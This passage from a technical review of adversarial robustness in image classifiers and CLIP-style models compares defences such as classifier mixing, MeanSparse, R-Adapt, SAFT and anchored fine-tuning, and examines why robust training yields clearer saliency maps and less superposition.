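The method works because robust classifiers tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Standard classifiers don't have this useful property, since an attacker can make them wrong with almost complete confidence. Bai and colleagues therefore ignore the standard classifier's confidence and give its chosen class a probability of 1. The robust classifier can then overrule it only if

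robust probability of its own choice − robust probability of the standard choice > (1 − α) / α.

If α is 0.6, the robust classifier needs a lead of 0.67 to overrule the standard one. On an unaltered picture of a cat, the standard classifier correctly answers "cat", while the robust one gives 50% to "dog" and 40% to "cat". The robust classifier's lead is only 0.10, so the combined answer is "cat". An attacker then makes the standard classifier answer "ship". If the robust classifier gives 80% to "cat" and 5% to "ship", its lead of 0.75 is large enough to keep the combined answer "cat". If α were below 0.5, the required lead would be more than 1, and the robust classifier could never overrule the standard one.

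The combination is weakest on attacked images that the robust classifier labels correctly but with low confidence. If the robust classifier gives 60% to the correct label, "cat", and 10% to "ship", its lead is too small, and the combination answers "ship". Bai and colleagues reduce this problem by transforming the robust classifier's scores to widen the gap between confident and unconfident answers. The transformation has three adjustable numbers, which they choose to maximise clean accuracy while keeping robust accuracy above a set level.

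On CIFAR-100, the best single robust model at the time had 75.22% clean and 42.67% robust accuracy. The combination reached 83.08% and 41.80%, gaining 7.86 points of clean accuracy and losing 0.87 points of robust accuracy. This is a far better exchange than TRADES offered on CIFAR-10, where changing β between 1 and 5 traded clean and robust accuracy roughly one for one. The combination therefore probably improves on the best trade-off previously available.

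The comparison isn't quite equal, though, because the combination runs two networks for each image, and the standard one can use outside training data. On ImageNet, for example, Bai and colleagues could use models pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k. In 2025, Wu and colleagues trained a single vision transformer that does about as well, although it has been tested only with AutoAttack.

Bai and colleagues tested their combination with attacks designed for it. Giving the standard classifier's choice a probability of 1 makes its output flat, which masks the gradient, so they needed attacks that worked around this.

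### Editing a trained network, and how the gain disappeared

MeanSparse also creates flat outputs, and it shows what can happen when the first tests don't deal with them properly. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, reasoned that adversarially trained networks still carry some non-robust features as small variations around an average value. Their method removes those variations from a finished network:

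1. Freeze the network's weights.
2. Run the whole training set through the network, and record the mean and standard deviation of each channel (one of the many feature maps inside a layer).
3. In front of each activation function, insert a filter that replaces any value close to the channel's mean with the mean itself.
4. Try different widths for the filter, measured in standard deviations, and keep the one that gives the highest robust accuracy without hurting clean accuracy.

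For example, if a channel has a mean of 0.2 and the filter covers 0.25 on either side, every value from −0.05 to 0.45 becomes 0.2, so an attacker who raises a value from 0.3 to 0.4 does not affect the next layer.

On CIFAR-10, the edit left clean accuracy almost unchanged and seemed to improve the most robust network of the time. Stronger attacks later lowered the edited networks' scores, as mentioned earlier, and the table compares them with the original networks:

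| Dataset, ℓ∞ budget | Original network, AutoAttack | Edited network, AutoAttack | Edited network, lowest later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

The later figures are below those of the original networks, so there is no longer any evidence that the edit moved the frontier.

The filter masks gradients because the output is constant inside its range. Amini and colleagues added it after training because it would have blocked the gradients that training needs. It also blocks the gradients that PGD needs, but an attacker can get around this by computing gradients as if the filter weren't there and then checking each altered image on the real, edited network. AutoAttack's gradient-free attack evidently wasn't enough here.

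Step 4 may have added to the problem, because choosing the filter width that scores best against known attacks favours both widths that make the network more robust and widths that only disrupt those attacks.

The robust accuracy of earlier defences had fallen much further. Zhang and colleagues list five defences for CIFAR-10 that relied on masked gradients, and attacks designed for them had cut their robust accuracy to between 0% and 15%. A defence that adds a filter, a second model or a fixed component needs to be tested with an attack that takes the addition into account, which a fixed set of attacks like AutoAttack doesn't.

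### Adapting vision-language models

Adversarial training from scratch takes a lot of computation for large models, so researchers often start with a pretrained one. One such model, CLIP, learned from pictures and captions on the web and can classify an image by finding the caption that fits it best. Fine-tuning CLIP on attacked images makes it robust but damages its general abilities. FARE, a widely used version of this fine-tuning, trains the model to give each attacked image the same internal representation that the original CLIP gave the unaltered image. FARE still lowers CLIP's average clean accuracy across 16 datasets from 69.8% to 56.2%.

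Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, looked for the part of FARE that makes it robust. They replaced CLIP's layers with FARE's one after another and tested each hybrid on Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday objects. Replacing only the first layer raised robust accuracy from 0% to 55.0%, and also replacing the next component, the first attention block, raised it to 80.7%. FARE's first layer suppresses fine detail. Its first attention block gives nearly the same output for every image, even a blank white one. Replacing the deeper layers added little robustness and reduced clean accuracy on datasets unlike FARE's training images.

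Their method, R-Adapt, copies these two effects and leaves CLIP's weights alone. It blurs the image slightly and then mixes a fixed pattern into the output of the first attention block:

new output = α × fixed pattern + β × original output.

The simplest version takes the pattern from CLIP's response to a white image. The strongest version, R-Adapt+, learns it from 2,000 attacked images, whereas FARE trains on 1.28 million images. R-Adapt+ uses α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, so most of the block's output no longer depends on the input image.

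Nie and colleagues report these averages over the 16 datasets, with a budget of 4/255:

| Test | FARE | R-Adapt+ |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 56.2% | 67.0% |
| PGD | 53.7% | 53.5% |
| AutoAttack's PGD, cross-entropy loss | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| AutoAttack's PGD, rescaling-proof loss | 54.2% | 59.2% |
| FAB | 54.8% | 62.4% |
| Square Attack | 54.5% | 63.3% |

R-Adapt+ loses an average of 2.8 points of clean accuracy compared with the original CLIP, while FARE loses 13.6. R-Adapt+ loses more on some kinds of images, including about 9 points on pictures of food.

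The gain in robustness is doubtful. The researchers report a lead of 4.4 points, taken from the third row. But robust accuracy should reflect the strongest attack, which for R-Adapt+ is plain PGD. Judged by each model's lowest figure, the lead shrinks to 0.7 points. Oddly, AutoAttack's PGD is usually stronger than plain PGD but is weaker here. The gap is 9 points for the version that uses a white image (48.4% against 39.2%). The attacks may therefore be missing changes that would fool the model.

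On Caltech-256, simply blurring the image also raised CLIP's robust accuracy from 0% to 57.5%, with no change to the network. An attacker who knows about the blur could concentrate on smooth changes that pass through it. Similar changes have already defeated diffusion purifiers. Nie and colleagues report no attack designed for R-Adapt, so it isn't clear yet whether the method improves the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

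In *MMT-ARD*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of CLIP to imitate two larger ones, one robust and one standard, giving more weight to whichever was more confident about an image. One small model reached 63.48% clean accuracy, compared with 61.84% for a single-teacher baseline. Its robust accuracy rose from 49.00% to 49.34% at a budget of 1/255 but fell from 13.76% to 12.92% at 4/255. The table of results doesn't support the robust gain of 4.32 points given in the abstract. A different small network improved much more, from 45.84% to 49.48% clean accuracy and from 20.44% to 27.30% robust accuracy at 1/255. All the robust accuracies were measured with PGD alone.

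### Training only a few of the weights

Fine-tuning can also change only some of a network's weights, which saves memory and might preserve more of what the model has already learned. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) found in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* that 5% of the weights in a pretrained vision transformer received 68% of the total gradient during adversarial training. Setting those weights to zero in a finished robust network cut its robust accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70%, while doing the same to a random 5% cut it only to 39.48%.

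The SAFT method runs one round of adversarial training to find the weights with the largest gradients, then trains those and freezes the rest. The table compares it on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training of all the weights and with LoRA, a popular method that freezes the whole network and trains small added matrices. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Pretrained network | Undefended | All weights | LoRA | SAFT |
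|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 96.26% / 0% | 85.04% / 41.16% | 79.51% / 38.63% | 82.55% / 41.61% |
| ViT-S | 94.49% / 0% | 83.09% / 40.53% | 75.57% / 34.97% | 78.13% / 38.47% |
| Swin-B | 87.26% / 0% | 72.00% / 35.92% | 67.29% / 29.85% | 67.37% / 33.20% |

SAFT has higher clean and robust accuracy than LoRA on all three networks, so it is the better of the two when training every weight is impractical. It doesn't improve on full training. On ViT-B, it gains 0.45 points of robust accuracy but loses 2.5 points of clean accuracy, and on the other two networks it is worse on both. Defending ViT-B lowers its clean accuracy by 13.7 points with SAFT and 11.2 with full training. With the TRADES loss, SAFT gains 0.8 points of clean accuracy over full training and loses 0.3 points of robust accuracy, which is again a small trade-off.

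SAFT lowered peak memory use on ViT-B by about 15%, but each training step took as long as before because the program still computes gradients for every weight.

### Anchoring a model to its original self

*Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara, 2026) reports the entire trade-off curve for its method. Visual place recognition locates a camera by finding the most similar picture in a database of photographs with known locations. Researchers measure it by recall, the share of pictures for which the top match shows the right place. Kira and colleagues found that an attack with a budget of only 1/255 cut the recall of two leading models, SuperVLAD and BoQ, to 0.2% or less.

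Their training loss has three parts:

loss = ordinary loss on clean images + ranking loss on attacked images + ‖ f(x′) − f₀(x) ‖².

The ranking loss pushes the attacked picture closer to a photograph of the same place than to photographs of other places. It uses the hardest match, which is the photograph of that place that the model finds least similar. The last term is the anchor, which Kira and colleagues borrowed from FARE. It keeps the new model's description of the attacked picture, f(x′), close to the original model's description of the unaltered one, f₀(x). Without an anchor, the model can lower the ranking loss by changing its descriptions in ways that harm ordinary matching.

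Before running any experiments, the researchers decided to accept a loss of at most 5 points of clean recall. They then compared their method with plain adversarial training at every stage of training. The table shows the best robust recall on the validation images, averaged over attacks at 2/255 and 4/255.

| Largest clean loss allowed | SuperVLAD, plain | SuperVLAD, anchored | BoQ, plain | BoQ, anchored |
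|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0% | 47.3% | 0% | 55.3% |
| 10 points | 21.7% | 47.3% | 28.7% | 55.3% |
| No limit | 56.1% | 47.3% | 58.3% | 55.3% |

The anchored SuperVLAD lost 4.6 points of clean recall. Plain training produced no usable model within the 5-point limit, and it surpassed the anchored model's robustness only after losing 14.3 points, about three times as much. Anchoring therefore improves the trade-off between clean recall and robustness where the clean loss is small, but not where robustness matters more than clean recall.

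The anchor may not account for all of the improvement. A version without it reached 50.8% robust recall at a clean loss of 11.1 points, which is more than plain training achieved at that loss. That version also used a different ranking loss and an easier match, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

On new test sets, the anchored SuperVLAD lost much more clean recall, 12.3 points on average. The loss was only 1.6 points on a set of city pictures but 17 to 21 points on two sets with large changes in season or lighting. Part of this comes from fine-tuning itself, since a copy trained without any attacks lost 6.5 points on one of those two sets. These are the averages over the four test sets:

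| SuperVLAD | Clean recall | Robust recall, 2/255 | Robust recall, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain adversarial training, most robust version | 61.7% | 46.4% | 32.0% |
| Anchored | 71.9% | 46.1% | 22.8% |

At 2/255, anchoring keeps 10 more points of clean recall with almost the same robustness, which is a clear improvement. At 4/255, it also keeps 10 more points of clean recall but loses 9 points of robust recall.

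Kira and colleagues designed their attacks for this task, to target the ranking directly. Using five times as many attack steps or three random restarts did not change the result. Recall fell to zero at a budget of about 32/255, as it should if gradients are working properly. They didn't try attacks without gradients or attacks transferred from other models. To reduce the loss in unfamiliar conditions, they suggest applying the anchor to unlabelled pictures from the places where the system will operate, but have not yet tested this.

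## Why robust training can make explanations clearer

Adversarial training can unintentionally make a network's explanations clearer. When researchers plot the input gradients of an adversarially trained network as a saliency map, the map often traces the outline of the object in the picture. The same map for an ordinary network usually looks like random noise. Simple arithmetic about which classifiers an ℓ∞ attack damages most partly explains the difference, but it doesn't account for every case.

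### The first observations

Tsipras and colleagues described the effect in 2018, in the same paper as their theorem on how robustness can reduce accuracy. They plotted loss gradients for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a nine-class version of ImageNet, only rescaling the values and clipping the extremes. Comparable plots from standard networks had previously required elaborate processing.

They also let PGD alter images far beyond the training budget. On CIFAR-10, the networks were trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.314, and these changes could reach 4.7, about 15 times as large. Images altered using a standard network looked like noisy copies of the originals, while those altered using a robust network often looked like pictures of another class. Blending one of these with its original in varying proportions gave a smooth sequence from one class to the other. This is also evidence against gradient masking,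 since following the gradient produced meaningful changes. But the researchers judged all of this by eye and called the experiments exploratory.

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested what the networks were responding to by altering test images to destroy either texture or shape. In one test they repainted each photograph in the style of a random painting, which replaces fur or bark with brushstrokes but keeps the outlines. They scored each network only on images it had classified correctly before the change. As a control, they included a standard network that they deliberately undertrained so that its clean accuracy was close to that of some defended networks.

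| Network (ResNet-18) | Caltech-256: clean | Caltech-256: repainted | Tiny ImageNet: clean | Tiny ImageNet: repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.32% | 16.83% | 72.02% | 7.25% |
| Standard, incomplete training | 69.04% | 9.75% | 60.35% | 7.16% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 79.11% | 22.07% | 69.42% | 18.31% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.41% | 19.75% | 54.42% | 18.81% |

On Tiny ImageNet the shift towards shape is large, and training with a budget of 1/255 is enough to produce it, though this lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 points. The evidence from Caltech-256 is weaker. The standard network classified 14.0% of all test images correctly both before and after repainting, compared with 17.5% for the network trained at 1/255 and 13.1% for the one trained at 8/255. The network trained at 8/255 therefore scores better than the standard one only because the score leaves out the images it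 misclassified before repainting.

Other tests supported the same conclusion. Defended networks lost less accuracy than standard ones when the researchers pushed pixels towards pure black and white, which keeps outlines. In most cases, they lost more when the researchers cut images into squares and shuffled them, which keeps texture. Filtering the Caltech-256 images showed the clearest difference. With only coarse detail left, an adversarially trained network kept 71.1% of its correct answers and the standard one kept 15.8%. With only fine detail left, the adversarially trained network kept 3.6% and the standard one 16.5%. Much of the shift from texture to shape may therefore be a shift from fine detail to coarse.

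The kind of attack used in training matters too. Zhang and Zhu trained a network against small geometric distortions. It resisted PGD no better than a standard network, and its saliency maps looked quite different from those of a network trained with PGD.

### Why an ℓ∞ attack favours sparse gradients

A linear classifier answers with the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs, w · x. With labels y of +1 and −1, the margin y(w · x) is positive when the answer is right. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε moves every value by ε in whichever direction lowers the margin, so each weight wᵢ loses ε|wᵢ|:

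worst margin under ℓ∞ = y(w · x) − ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + |w₂| + …

An attacker with an ℓ2 budget does best by moving the input straight along the direction of the weights:

worst margin under ℓ2 = y(w · x) − ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ = √(w₁² + w₂² + …)

A classifier with weights 1, 0, 0 and 0 and one with four weights of 0.5 both have ‖w‖₂ = 1, so an ℓ2 attack of size 0.1 lowers either margin by 0.1. An ℓ∞ attack of the same size lowers the first margin by 0.1 and the second by 0.2. If the weights were spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, with ‖w‖₂ still 1, the ℓ∞ attack would lower the margin by 5.5.

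The two penalties also treat small weights differently. Suppose a strong feature has a weight of 1, a weak feature averages 0.05 in the direction of the correct label, and the budget is 0.1 in either norm.

| Weight on the weak feature | Average gain in margin | Extra loss to ℓ∞ attack | Extra loss to ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.012 |

The best weight is exactly zero against the ℓ∞ attack, for the same reason as in the invented task of Tsipras and colleagues. A small weight adds almost no penalty under the ℓ2 attack, because the penalty grows with the square of the weight. The best weight there is 0.58, and a larger ℓ2 budget would shrink it, but never to zero.

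The input gradient of a linear classifier is simply its list of weights, so a weight of zero is a blank pixel in the saliency map. When Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s, adversarial training at 0.2 reduced ‖w‖₁ from 41.08 to 13.69. That lowers the margin an attacker can remove from 8.2 to 2.7. (The number 13.69 also appears in the same table as an accuracy, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

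A deep network has a different gradient at every image, but it is nearly linear for very small changes, so the same calculation gives

worst loss ≈ ordinary loss + ε‖∇L(x)‖₁.

Training against small ℓ∞ attacks therefore penalises the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries at each training image. This penalty makes sparse gradients likely but doesn't guarantee them.

### A theorem for two-layer networks

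Lunk and colleagues supplied a proof in October 2026 for networks with one hidden layer and two classes, labelled 0 and 1. They analysed training that minimises

ordinary loss + ε × TV(f) + λ × weight decay,

where f is the network's output. Weight decay is half the sum of the squared weights, a common addition in training. TV is a total variation, which measures how far an attacker can push the output away from the label, divided by ε and averaged over the images.

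For example, suppose the network gives 0.9 for an image labelled 1, and an attacker can lower this to 0.6. If the loss is the distance between output and label, the ordinary loss is 0.1 and the worst loss is 0.4. The second term adds the difference of 0.3, so the objective matches adversarial training. If the loss is cross-entropy instead, the objective is closely related to adversarial training but not identical, as is also true of TRADES.

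As ε shrinks, the distance the attacker can move the output, divided by ε, approaches ‖∇f(x)‖₁ for ℓ∞ attacks. The theorem states that the trained networks (strictly, a subsequence of them) approach a function with the lowest possible ordinary risk which, among all such functions, minimises

E[ ‖∇f(x)‖₁ ] + α[f].

The Barron semi-norm [f] is the least weight decay needed to build f from a two-layer network of any width, and α is the limit of λ/ε. For a linear classifier, the expression becomes ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, which again favours weights of zero.

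The conditions are demanding. The number of training examples n and of hidden units m must grow without limit while ε and λ shrink in proportion, slowly enough that

log(n)^(3/2) / (ε√n) + 1 / (ε√m)

also goes to zero. The researchers suggest m = n and ε = λ = n^(−1/3) as one choice that works. With 50,000 examples the expression is then still about 6, and with a trillion it is about 1.5, so the theorem describes a limit that no real dataset comes near. It also assumes that data can occur everywhere in the input region, whereas photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible images.

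In the theorem, the gradient penalty only breaks ties between functions with equally low risk. Under these assumptions, cross-entropy produces no ties, because only one function gives the right probabilities everywhere. The distance loss produces ties only where both classes are equally likely. At the budgets used in practice, the penalty instead competes with the ordinary loss, and that competition probably causes the sparsity of real networks.

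A two-dimensional example shows the predicted shape. Points in a central square are labelled at random, with equal odds for each class, so the data don't determine where the boundary should run there. Standard training produced a winding boundary through the square that fit the noise. Training against ℓ∞ attacks produced a boundary with long stretches parallel to the axes, where the output depends on only one of the two inputs. Training against ℓ2 attacks produced a roughly diagonal boundary.

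### How sparse the gradients of real networks are

Lunk and colleagues then measured gradients in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and in the ImageNet ResNet-50s that Salman and colleagues trained in 2020. At a small budget, the CIFAR-10 network kept nearly all its clean accuracy, and its gradients were already sparser (more of their values lay below a fixed threshold) and had a much lower ℓ1 norm. The ImageNet networks behaved similarly. Someone who wants sparser saliency maps and doesn't need much robustness can therefore get them with a small loss of accuracy.

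Counting values below a threshold has a flaw, since halving every value in a gradient would raise the count without changing the picture. The researchers therefore also used Hoyer sparsity, which ignores scale. For a gradient g with d values, it is

(√d − ‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1).

Hoyer sparsity is 0 when all the values are equally large and 1 when only one is nonzero. It also rose with the ℓ∞ budget on both datasets. Increasing weight decay hardly affected it. Training against ℓ2 attacks changed the network's robustness and the size of its gradients but didn't raise Hoyer sparsity, which fell at larger budgets. The ℓ2 result is the best evidence for the ℓ1 explanation, because the linear calculation predicts it when only the norm changes.

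It is less certain how much the extra sparsity helps a reader. In a two-layer network that distinguished frogs from ships, Hoyer sparsity was 0.12 after standard training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the total variation objective. A map of 3,072 values of normally distributed random noise would score about 0.21. A sparser map is therefore not necessarily clearer, and readability must depend partly on where the large values fall. The maps are also not literally sparse, since most values in the ImageNet networks were close to zero but very few were exactly zero.

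### Robust models ignore changes that real images never show

Sparsity also can't explain why large adversarial examples for networks trained against ℓ2 attacks resemble other classes. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found the same effect with randomized smoothing, which relies on random noise. When they used gradients to change an image and raise the score of a chosen class, the image came to look like that class. Researchers call gradients with this property perceptually aligned.

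In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) proposed an explanation that covers all these defences. Real images are a small subset of all possible pixel grids, partly because their neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. One can picture this subset as a curved surface, the data manifold, inside the space of all images. A small change to a photograph may keep it on the surface, as when a cat's head turns slightly, or move it off, as when static is added.

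As a toy example, suppose images have only two pixels, which are equal in every real image. The three linear classifiers below then agree on all the data, and each gives a score of 1.2 when both pixels are 0.6.

| Weights | Largest change from an ℓ∞ attack of 0.1 | Largest change from an ℓ2 attack of 0.1 | Share of the gradient that points off the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0% |
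| 2 and 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 11 and −9 | 2.0 | 1.42 | 99% |

Nothing in the data makes standard training favor one of these classifiers over another. Robust training rules out the third, whose huge weights cancel on real images but not on attacked ones. The table also shows that sparsity doesn't guarantee alignment with the manifold. The second classifier is the sparsest, and an ℓ∞ attack damages it no more than it damages the first, yet half of its gradient points off the manifold.

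The last column divides the squared length of the off-manifold part of the gradient by that of the whole gradient. Srinivas and colleagues proved that this share is also a measure of off-manifold robustness. If u is a small amount of normally distributed noise and u_off is the part of it that leaves the manifold, then

E[ (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ] / E[ (f(x + u) − f(x))² ]

approaches the same share as the noise shrinks. The proof replaces f(x + u) − f(x) with the gradient times u, which is accurate for small changes. A model that ignores off-manifold noise must therefore have a gradient that runs along the manifold. This comes close to restating one property as another, and it leaves open why robust training would produce either.

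They argue that robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but a classifier needs some sensitivity along the data manifold to tell the classes apart. It needs none off the manifold, so it can reduce sensitivity there without misclassifying more training images. They give an argument of this kind for linear models and experiments for deep ones, but no general proof.

A second theorem shows that the gradient of a Bayes classifier, the best possible classifier, is zero on any part of the image that is independent of the label. If cats and dogs appear in front of the same kinds of background, the best classifier's map leaves the background blank. If the background does help to predict the class, even the best classifier may highlight it. A viewer may then find the map confusing although it is correct.

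To test the idea, the researchers trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 to increasing levels of robustness, using several methods. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. All the methods produced the same pattern as robustness increased. At first, only the models' sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell, while their gradients became more perceptually aligned. Beyond a certain point, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, clean accuracy dropped steeply, and alignment got worse. The gradients were therefore most readable at an intermediate level of robustness, before most of the accuracy loss.

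The researchers compared these gradients with the output of a diffusion model, which estimates how to change an image to make it more typical of its class. No people rated the gradients. The diffusion model is an imperfect standard because making an image more typical can mean changing parts of the background that a Bayes classifier would ignore. A more direct test used MNIST digits with a letter A added as a distraction. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in a robust network.

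### Training for readable gradients instead of robustness

If robustness produces readable gradients, the reverse might also hold. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks on unaltered images only, and added a term to the loss that rewards aligned gradients:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × Σ over classes c of [ 1 − cos( ∇f_c(x), g(x, c) ) ].

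Here ∇f_c(x) is the gradient of the score for class c, and g(x, c) is a target that shows how x should change to look more like class c. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way. The researchers tried several targets. The simplest pointed from the image towards one arbitrary picture of the class, or towards the average of all its training pictures. The most elaborate came from a diffusion model. They tested the networks with AutoAttack:

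| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Robust, ℓ2 0.5 | Robust, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Aligned with one picture per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Aligned with class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Aligned with diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

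Aligning the gradients made the networks much more robust, although they weren't trained on adversarial examples. But it still lowered clean accuracy. The version based on the diffusion model lost 15 points, compared with 7 for ℓ2 adversarial training, and was less robust at the ℓ2 budget.

The same method did better with little data. On STL, which has 5,000 training images, it reached 74.79% clean accuracy and 65.96% robust accuracy under ℓ2, compared with 54.99% and 46.04% for ℓ2 adversarial training. The diffusion model may have added information that adversarial training lacked, but that can't fully explain the gap, because the class averages also beat adversarial training, with 70.66% clean and 58.90% robust accuracy.

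It is less clear whether human-like gradients cause the robustness. On CIFAR-10, pointing every gradient towards one arbitrary picture worked about as well as using the class average. A direction towards a fixed picture changes smoothly as the image changes, so the networks may have become robust because the targets were smooth, regardless of how they looked to people. Training with equally smooth targets that are meaningless to people would distinguish between the two explanations.

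Ganz and colleagues also added their term to existing defences. In ℓ2 adversarial training, it raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points but lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points. In TRADES, it raised clean accuracy from 83.04% to 84.59% and robust accuracy under ℓ∞ from 43.54% to 45.78%. The TRADES baseline seems weak, since its robust accuracy is 13 points below that of the original TRADES network under PGD. AutoAttack is stronger than PGD, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

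### Overlapping features inside the network

Robust training may affect how easy a network's internal units are to interpret, as well as its saliency maps. With superposition, a layer with 20 units can store 100 features if few of them are active at once, because their directions overlap only slightly. Single units are then hard to interpret because each responds to several unrelated features. The overlap may also help attackers. If a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 30 others, an attacker who raises all 30 by 0.1 also raises the first by 0.3.

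Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that small models with more superposition were easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that, in small classifiers, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed when every feature had its own direction. Robust accuracy fell steadily as more features shared the same number of dimensions.

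Nobody has a list of a large network's features, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Among ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet at ℓ2 budgets from 0 to 5, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately, which suggests that those networks' features overlap less. But activity that varies along fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, even if the features within those directions overlapped just as much.

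Adversarial training may reduce superposition because models lose non-robust features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* tests this with 100 artificial features, 30 strong and 70 weak. The adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak features in all four settings, while the standard models dropped none in two of them. But the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and by a rough calculation, the attack budget was more than four times the largest value a weak feature could take. Keeping the weak features would therefore have done little to improve the models' performance in this set-up.

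Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted the effective number of features with

F = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the share of the layer's total activity that belongs to feature i. Four features with equal shares count as 4. If one has 97% and the others 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of units gives the amount of superposition. In networks with plenty of capacity for a simple task, adversarial training increased F while also making the network more robust. With harder tasks or smaller networks, it reduced F. The pattern held for several kinds of network on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

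Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is a primary cause of adversarial examples, the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable, because a robust network has to give up the capacity that overlapping features provide. The results of Bereska and colleagues suggest that the trade-off depends on how much spare capacity the network has, which fits the earlier finding that a larger network became robust on MNIST without losing clean accuracy. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* leaves open whether less overlap would make real robust networks noticeably easier for people to understand.

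## Where the gains in explainability fail

A saliency map can look clear and still misrepresent the model's decision. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (Kim, Seo and Jeon, 2019) gives the example of Guided Backpropagation, which alters gradients to produce sharp pictures. Other researchers proved that it partly reconstructs the input image and that the result has little to do with the model's decision. The sharper gradients of adversarially trained networks might have the same fault, so Kim and colleagues tested whether they identify the pixels that affect the decision. They mostly did, but accuracy on clean images fell as the maps improved. Later studies found that the gain in explainability also depends on the perturbation budget, the data and the test used to measure it.

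### Removing the highlighted pixels

Kim and colleagues ran two tests on CIFAR-10. In Remove and Retrain (ROAR), they used a network's map to rank the pixels of every image, replaced the highest-ranked ones with a constant value and trained a new network on the altered images. If the map had picked out the important pixels, the new network should do badly. In Keep and Retrain (KAR), they replaced the lowest-ranked pixels instead, so the new network should do well. They replaced between 10% and 90% of the pixels, averaged the results of three new networks each time and compared them with results for a random ranking.

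Across networks trained at many budgets, larger budgets gave better scores in almost every case, and clean accuracy fell almost steadily as the scores rose. The one exception was in KAR, for the plain loss gradient of networks trained against ℓ2 attacks.

The norm used in training also affected the results, with ℓ2 doing better in ROAR and ℓ∞ in KAR at the same clean accuracy. The researchers concluded that ℓ2 training is better for identifying important pixels and ℓ∞ training for identifying unimportant ones. This fits Lunk and colleagues' explanation that ℓ∞ training pushes small gradient values towards zero.

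Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values gave better scores than the gradient alone, with no change to the network. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest combining adversarial training with better methods for producing saliency maps, which might give equally good explanations with a smaller perturbation budget.

These results come from a small network with only 73.6% clean accuracy after standard training, so the size of the trade-off may differ in current models. ROAR also measures whether the highlighted pixels are useful to a new network, which is not quite the same as whether the original network used them. If a classifier recognises ships by the water, for example, a faithful map gets a low score because a new network can still learn from the hull. Some of the improvement may therefore come from robust networks using more informative pixels, rather than from more faithful maps.

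### A possible reason in the shape of the data

Kim and colleagues also tested an early version of the data-manifold explanation. They trained a generator to compress and reconstruct images, then measured how far each adversarial example was from its reconstruction. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial examples for robust networks were closer to their reconstructions than those for standard networks. Larger training budgets reduced the distance further.

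They suggest that standard training tilts the decision boundary along directions in which the data hardly vary. For example, suppose cats lie near (x₁, x₂) = (−1, 0) and dogs near (1, 0), with x₂ almost always close to zero. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ + 10x₂ gets nearly every case right, but its gradient points almost entirely along x₂. An attacker has to move a cat by only 0.1 in that direction to cross the boundary. Without the tilt, the classifier uses x₁ alone, its gradient points from cats towards dogs, and the attacker needs a change of 1.

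The researchers found that adversarial training removed the tilt on an artificial dataset with two numbers per example, but they didn't test the idea on images. The dataset's published settings also mistakenly give both classes the same centre.

### Tests that disagree

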